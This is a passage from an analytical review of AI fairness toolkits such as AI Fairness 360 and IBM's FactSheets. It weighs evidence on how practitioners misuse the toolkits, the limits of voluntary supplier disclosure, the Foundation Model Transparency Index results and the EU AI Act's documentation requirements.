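The totals of 99 and seven exaggerate the imbalance between metrics and mitigation algorithms, because a developer might well calculate ten metrics and apply one algorithm. The number of projects is a better guide, and over the projects' whole history, Cannavale and colleagues found mitigation algorithms in only four of the 20. The imbalance is also weaker for AI Fairness 360 than for the other toolkits, since it accounts for six of the seven mitigation calls. But those six calls could come from just two or three projects, so they don't establish that its algorithms are popular.

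A more serious problem is that much of the sample is probably coursework, although the researchers had tried to exclude teaching material. Ten of the 20 projects began and ended between 19 September and 17 December 2024, roughly one university term, and two of the ten have the same course code in their names. A term project that a student abandons after adding a fairness metric is weak evidence of how a bank or hospital works.

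This also undermines the claim in the title of Cannavale and colleagues' paper, that developers set up fairness checks and forget them. They report that code for measuring bias stayed in place for a median of about 620 days, against 140 days for mitigation code. But only one of the 20 projects, a platform for running models called KServe, has a commit history longer than 620 days, so the median can't describe a typical project in the sample. The safer conclusion is that very few public projects use these toolkits to build a working model, and most of those that do only measure bias.

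Private code might look different, but most lenders and hospitals don't publish theirs. Evidence from companies is limited, but when Balayn and colleagues recruited participants in 2022, they could find few practitioners who worked regularly with AI Fairness 360. Research and teaching may therefore account for many of the toolkit's downloads and forks. Bellamy and colleagues had wanted researchers to use it to compare algorithms, but they had also wanted to move fairness research into industry.

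None of these studies tracked a deployed model to find out what happened to the patients, borrowers or students it was used to assess. A practitioner who misreads a metric might make a decision worse, or might make no difference because the organisation ignores the metric anyway. Researchers can't tell which happened from code repositories or from a session of an hour or two with a fictional client.

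### Whether employers or toolkits cause the misuse

One defence of the toolkits is that practitioners misuse them because employers give them no time to do better. There is good evidence that employers neglect fairness work. Of the 31 people in Deng's survey who said whether their workplace had a defined fairness process, only 5 said it did. Several of Balayn's participants set up training and tools, or looked into harms, as volunteers. Others said they could point out a problem but that whoever had commissioned the model would decide whether to deploy it. One described a job interview in which a manager dismissed their concern about what a music service ought to recommend, because the company was "all about revenue".

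Employers' worries may also help explain why developers rarely use mitigation algorithms. One participant said that a company that changes some of a model's predictions after training would have to defend this in public, and that people might see the change as adding bias. Cannavale and colleagues suggest more technical reasons, including lost accuracy and the work of fitting a new library into an existing system. Their data can't show which of these reasons matters most.

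Time pressure at work can't fully explain these mistakes, because people also made them in research sessions. Balayn's participants had no manager present and no product to ship, yet 12 of them accepted the toolkits uncritically. This isn't a clean test, because the sessions were short and people bring their working habits with them. Even so, it seems unlikely that a longer deadline alone would have taught Deng's participants that a model can infer a student's sex from other columns.

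How well practitioners assess fairness seems to depend largely on what they know. Three of Balayn's participants were new to fairness but had long experience of machine learning, and they checked how well the model worked for different groups without having heard of the relevant metrics. People with some fairness training but less general experience often didn't check this. Deng's participants knew they were missing something and, according to Balayn and colleagues, wanted help from experts in the subject. That expertise has to come from outside the toolkit, for example from an employer.

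Who is to blame probably depends on the mistake. Toolkits that handle only two outcomes lead people to convert a predicted mark into a pass or fail, and developers can fix that. Deleting the column for sex shows a gap in training, though a warning in the software might catch the mistake. Employers have the most influence over what happens after the measurement, since they decide whether anyone has the time to investigate a bad result and the authority to change the model. None of these studies varied how much time participants had. An experiment that gave some practitioners an hour and others a week with the same toolkit and data would show how much of the misuse is due to time pressure.

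## FactSheets and the case against voluntary disclosure by suppliers

AI Fairness 360 helps a company test its own model for bias, but a customer who buys the model learns the results only if the company shares them. The FactSheet was meant to give customers this information. Seven IBM researchers, including Mojsilović, posted the first version of *FactSheets* in August 2018. A 2019 revision added six authors, and the journal version that year added one more.

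### What goes into a FactSheet

The supplier of an AI service fills in the FactSheet. The main reader is the customer, usually a developer who sends data to the service over the internet and builds on what comes back. The authors modelled the document on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a supplier's own written assurance that a product meets stated requirements, usually based on the supplier's own tests. The suggested questions fall into five groups:

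- Statement of purpose: What is the intended use of the output? What algorithms does the service use?
- Basic performance: On which datasets did the supplier test the service, and has any third party tested it?
- Safety, which includes fairness: Did the supplier check each dataset for bias? Can people whom the service harms seek redress?
- Security: How could someone attack or abuse the service?
- Lineage: What data did the supplier train the models on, and when did it last update them?

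The 2019 revision includes a completed FactSheet for a fictitious fingerprint service that controls access to call centres. The supplier admits that people with a history of manual labour will get poorer results, that they have no means of redress, and that no third party has tested the service. The supplier checked for bias by testing its own employees and other office workers in the building, and saw no systematic differences. A careful buyer would notice that office workers are the wrong group to test for a problem that affects manual workers. A FactSheet can therefore expose a weak test even when nobody has checked the answers, though a real supplier, unlike this invented one, could lose sales by being so frank.

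Real suppliers may withhold information. *FactSheets* accepts "Proprietary" as an answer, and the fingerprint company gives it when asked how it monitors the service for declining performance. But there are limits. The supplier of a commercial fraud detector, for example, could keep its algorithm secret but should still be able to name the type of algorithm and explain some sample outputs. Suppliers may also add test results but not remove them, and they must issue a new version of the FactSheet whenever the service changes.

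### The authors' case for starting voluntarily

Mojsilović and her co-authors proposed that FactSheets be voluntary "initially". They wanted suppliers and customers to agree first on what suppliers should report and how they should test it. They also wanted to leave suppliers room to innovate, and warned that compulsory outside checks against immature requirements could stifle a young industry. Meanwhile, they expected customers to ask for FactSheets and competitors to copy each other until the documents became a de facto requirement, like the Energy Star label on appliances.

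They supported this with George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons". Suppose half of all AI services are worth $100,000 a year to a customer and half are worth $40,000, and customers can't tell which is which. They will pay about $70,000, the average. If a good service costs $80,000 to run, its supplier leaves the market and only the bad services remain. A FactSheet could prevent this by letting the good supplier show what it offers.

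But this works only if the bad supplier can't publish an equally impressive FactSheet, so the economic case for disclosure also requires a way to catch false statements. The authors offered two ways to do this. FactSheets could form the basis of service agreements, which customers could enforce. And if standards defined each test precisely enough, customers could repeat it themselves, which would avoid what the authors called "the onerous requirement of third-party testing". The second idea suits a large customer with its own data scientists better than a small one, and the authors note that many businesses lack the expertise to evaluate AI services.

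They contrasted self-declaration with third-party certification, in which an independent body confirms that a product meets the requirements. They described certification as mandatory, but their own examples show that who does the testing and whether the law requires it are separate matters. US manufacturers must declare that consumer products comply with safety rules, but they can often rely on their own tests. An accepted laboratory must test children's products. Data repositories can choose to buy an outside certificate for a small fee. A government can therefore make FactSheets compulsory without requiring anyone to certify them.

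The FactSheets paper says certification might eventually follow, but "probably only" for the highest-stakes services, regulated business processes and enterprise applications, and public-sector uses. Those categories would probably include bank lending and welfare decisions, so they cover more than "only" suggests.

### Selective reporting and the lack of an outside check

An obvious objection is that suppliers will report the tests that make them look good. The FactSheets paper anticipates this and calls for common standards to fix the metrics and test conditions, because a supplier might pick ones that flatter its service. It says such decisions "should not be left to the discretion of the supplier". Yet its questionnaire asks the supplier which metrics it used and why, so suppliers keep that discretion until the standards are written.

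Those standards have been slow to develop. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time still does not exist, and that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. The voluntary period was supposed to produce agreement on such standards, but on fairness it largely hasn't.

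The ban on erasing results helps less than it seems to, because a supplier can leave a bad result out in the first place. Suppose a biased model has a 30% chance of passing a fairness test on a small sample. If the supplier tests it on five independent samples, the chance of at least one pass to publish is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The authors had a partial answer, since they expected software to fill in most of the FactSheet "in a secure auditable manner" while the supplier built the service. A log of all five tests would reveal any failures, but only to someone with the right to see it and a reason to look.

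The FactSheets paper also cites Paul Nemitz's argument that industry's participation should not stand in the way of legislation, but doesn't answer it and moves on to certification in the next paragraph. Critics can fairly say that the paper underrates the need for outside checks, but not that it opposes regulation.

### What IBM learned from making FactSheets

*A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes lessons from documenting nearly two dozen models, for tasks ranging from translation to forecasting crop yields. Mojsilović is one of its five authors. In the paper's seven-step method, a small team interviews the people who will read the FactSheet and those who will supply the facts, designs a template and tries filling it in. The people who built and tested the model then complete the template, readers evaluate the result, and the team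 repeats the process for the next audience.

Their main conclusion is that "one size does not fit all". A developer browsing a catalogue of models and a city's ethics board need different facts. This is probably right, but it weakens the market argument of 2018. Shoppers can compare refrigerators by energy use because every manufacturer reports the same measure. If each supplier designs its own template, comparison gets harder, and the supplier also decides which questions to drop. IBM's ten-question template for its model catalogue covers bias and poor performance but omits third-party tests, consent and redress, all of which were in the earlier list.

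Richards and colleagues present no data on whether FactSheets helped anyone make a better decision. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, came closer to providing such data. For three months, they followed an AI organisation in healthcare that was documenting four models, including one that predicts the risk of death during a hospital stay. They held 17 interviews with 16 people, seven with those making the FactSheets and ten with intended readers. Only two of the four FactSheets were finished, so the ten readers discussed those two.

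The readers rated the documents highly on seven aspects of quality, including completeness and clarity, and nine of the ten preferred them to the earlier documentation. Each person making a FactSheet spent only 6 to 24 hours on it, for a total of 39 hours for one finished model and 33 for the other, not counting the readers' time. One data scientist skipped the interviews with readers to save time, and then had to rewrite much of the document.

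This is decent evidence that FactSheets help colleagues find information that had been scattered across documents and people's memories. But all three researchers worked at IBM and had helped devise the method, so the evidence isn't independent. They also asked whether readers found the FactSheets useful, not whether the contents were true, so a FactSheet that overstated a model's accuracy could have scored just as well.

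Three of the readers wanted more about what set the model apart from competitors, although the template already had a field for this. Two wanted to know what counts as a good or bad score, much as early users of AI Fairness 360 had wanted a cut-off. One, who worked on regulation, asked for the known risks and what the team had done about them. A supplier writing one document for both sales staff and risk officers will probably feel pressure to make it reassuring.

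### Whether documentation can earn public trust

None of the 16 people was a patient or anyone else whom the models might affect. The 2018 questionnaire asks about such people, including whether they consented and can withdraw their data, and the authors wrote that those potentially affected "must be able to audit the systems". But the answers are mainly for the customer. A call-centre worker locked out by the fingerprint reader would have no reason to know the FactSheet existed.

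Bran Knowles of Lancaster University and IBM researcher John Richards develop this criticism further in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021). Richards also co-wrote the journal version of *FactSheets* and the later methodology. He and Knowles argue that most people never choose to use AI but are "subject to" it, often without knowing, so they can't take their business away from an untrustworthy supplier. They also couldn't be expected to read and judge a document for every system that affects them. In Knowles and Richards's view, people need assurance that a competent authority has examined the system and can punish violations.

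Knowles and Richards therefore call internal documentation "necessary but insufficient", and list having many self-certifications among the things that undermine public trust. Citing *ABOUT ML*, a documentation project of the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, they say that writing documentation improves communication within a team and prompts people to consider ethical implications. Supplier's declarations also help a company choose components and combine them safely. But the public worries about the whole system, and a good component doesn't guarantee that the system is trustworthy.

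This argument is theoretical. It isn't based on a survey of the public or a test of whether audits increase trust, and a weak regulator could give people false confidence. The argument is still a serious problem for the market case, because the people with the most to lose from a bad lending or hiring model are usually not its customers. If a bank is satisfied with a model that wrongly refuses some applicants, competition between the bank's suppliers won't help those applicants.

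IBM also has a commercial interest in FactSheets, which it has built into watsonx.governance, software that it sells to companies for managing their AI models. This is a reason to want independent studies, but it doesn't explain the preference for voluntary disclosure very well, since IBM would probably sell more governance software if the law required companies to document their models. IBM's interest as a supplier of AI services is more relevant, because compulsory outside testing would add to its costs.

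### IBM's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best recent evidence on voluntary disclosure concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company disclosed enough about a topic such as training data, energy use or risk testing. The average score was about 41, and IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions.

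IBM earned all 34 points for the resources used to build its model, Granite 3.3, and was the only company to disclose the sources of its licensed data. Its competitors therefore can't easily claim that such disclosure is impossible. FactSheets may have led to this openness, but IBM's wider priorities could equally explain it.

The score also does not show whether Granite is fair or safe, or whether IBM's statements are accurate. Wan and colleagues scored IBM on a report that IBM wrote. Two scorers judged whether each disclosure met the criteria, and companies could then clarify or add to their answers, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. The scorers did not test the model or inspect IBM's records. A company could earn some points by stating that it lacked the information and naming who held it.

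The most important of IBM's five missing points is how far the training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the model. No company adequately disclosed this. A model trained on the test questions can score high without being good at the task, so the omission makes the reported results harder to trust.

The index gives mixed support for the 2018 prediction that market pressure would spread disclosure. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, the kind of customer the IBM authors had in mind. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues put in the same category, scored only 39. Another company declined to take part because it considered such transparency inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

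Participation has also fallen. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. The average score fell by 17 points, partly because 55 of the indicators were new and others had become stricter, but some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reported its training compute and energy use. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to fix many of these gaps, and suggest considering regulation.

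### What the EU has made compulsory

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, requires documentation but leaves most of the assessment to suppliers, whom it calls providers. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, the provider must prepare technical documentation covering its design, data, testing and potentially discriminatory impacts. The file must include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed, which partly addresses the problem of suppliers running five tests and publishing one. Regulators can demand the file and fine companies that give them misleading information, so a supplier can no longer refuse them simply by calling the information proprietary. Customers, however, receive instructions for use rather than the whole file.

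For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, credit and welfare, the provider checks its own compliance and signs an EU declaration of conformity. An outside body must take part in assessing some biometric systems, mainly where the provider hasn't fully applied recognised standards. AI built into products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, follows the rules for those products. The EU has therefore made the supplier's declaration that IBM's researchers favoured compulsory, but it requires less outside certification than they expected for the public sector and regulated businesses.

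Most of this doesn't apply yet, because in June 2026 the European Parliament adopted an amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the listed high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and that AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The main obligations did not change. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

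Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). But until the end of 2027, an employer in the EU that buys a hiring system can't rely on the Act's high-risk documentation rules, and will have to negotiate for that information or accept whatever the supplier chooses to disclose.
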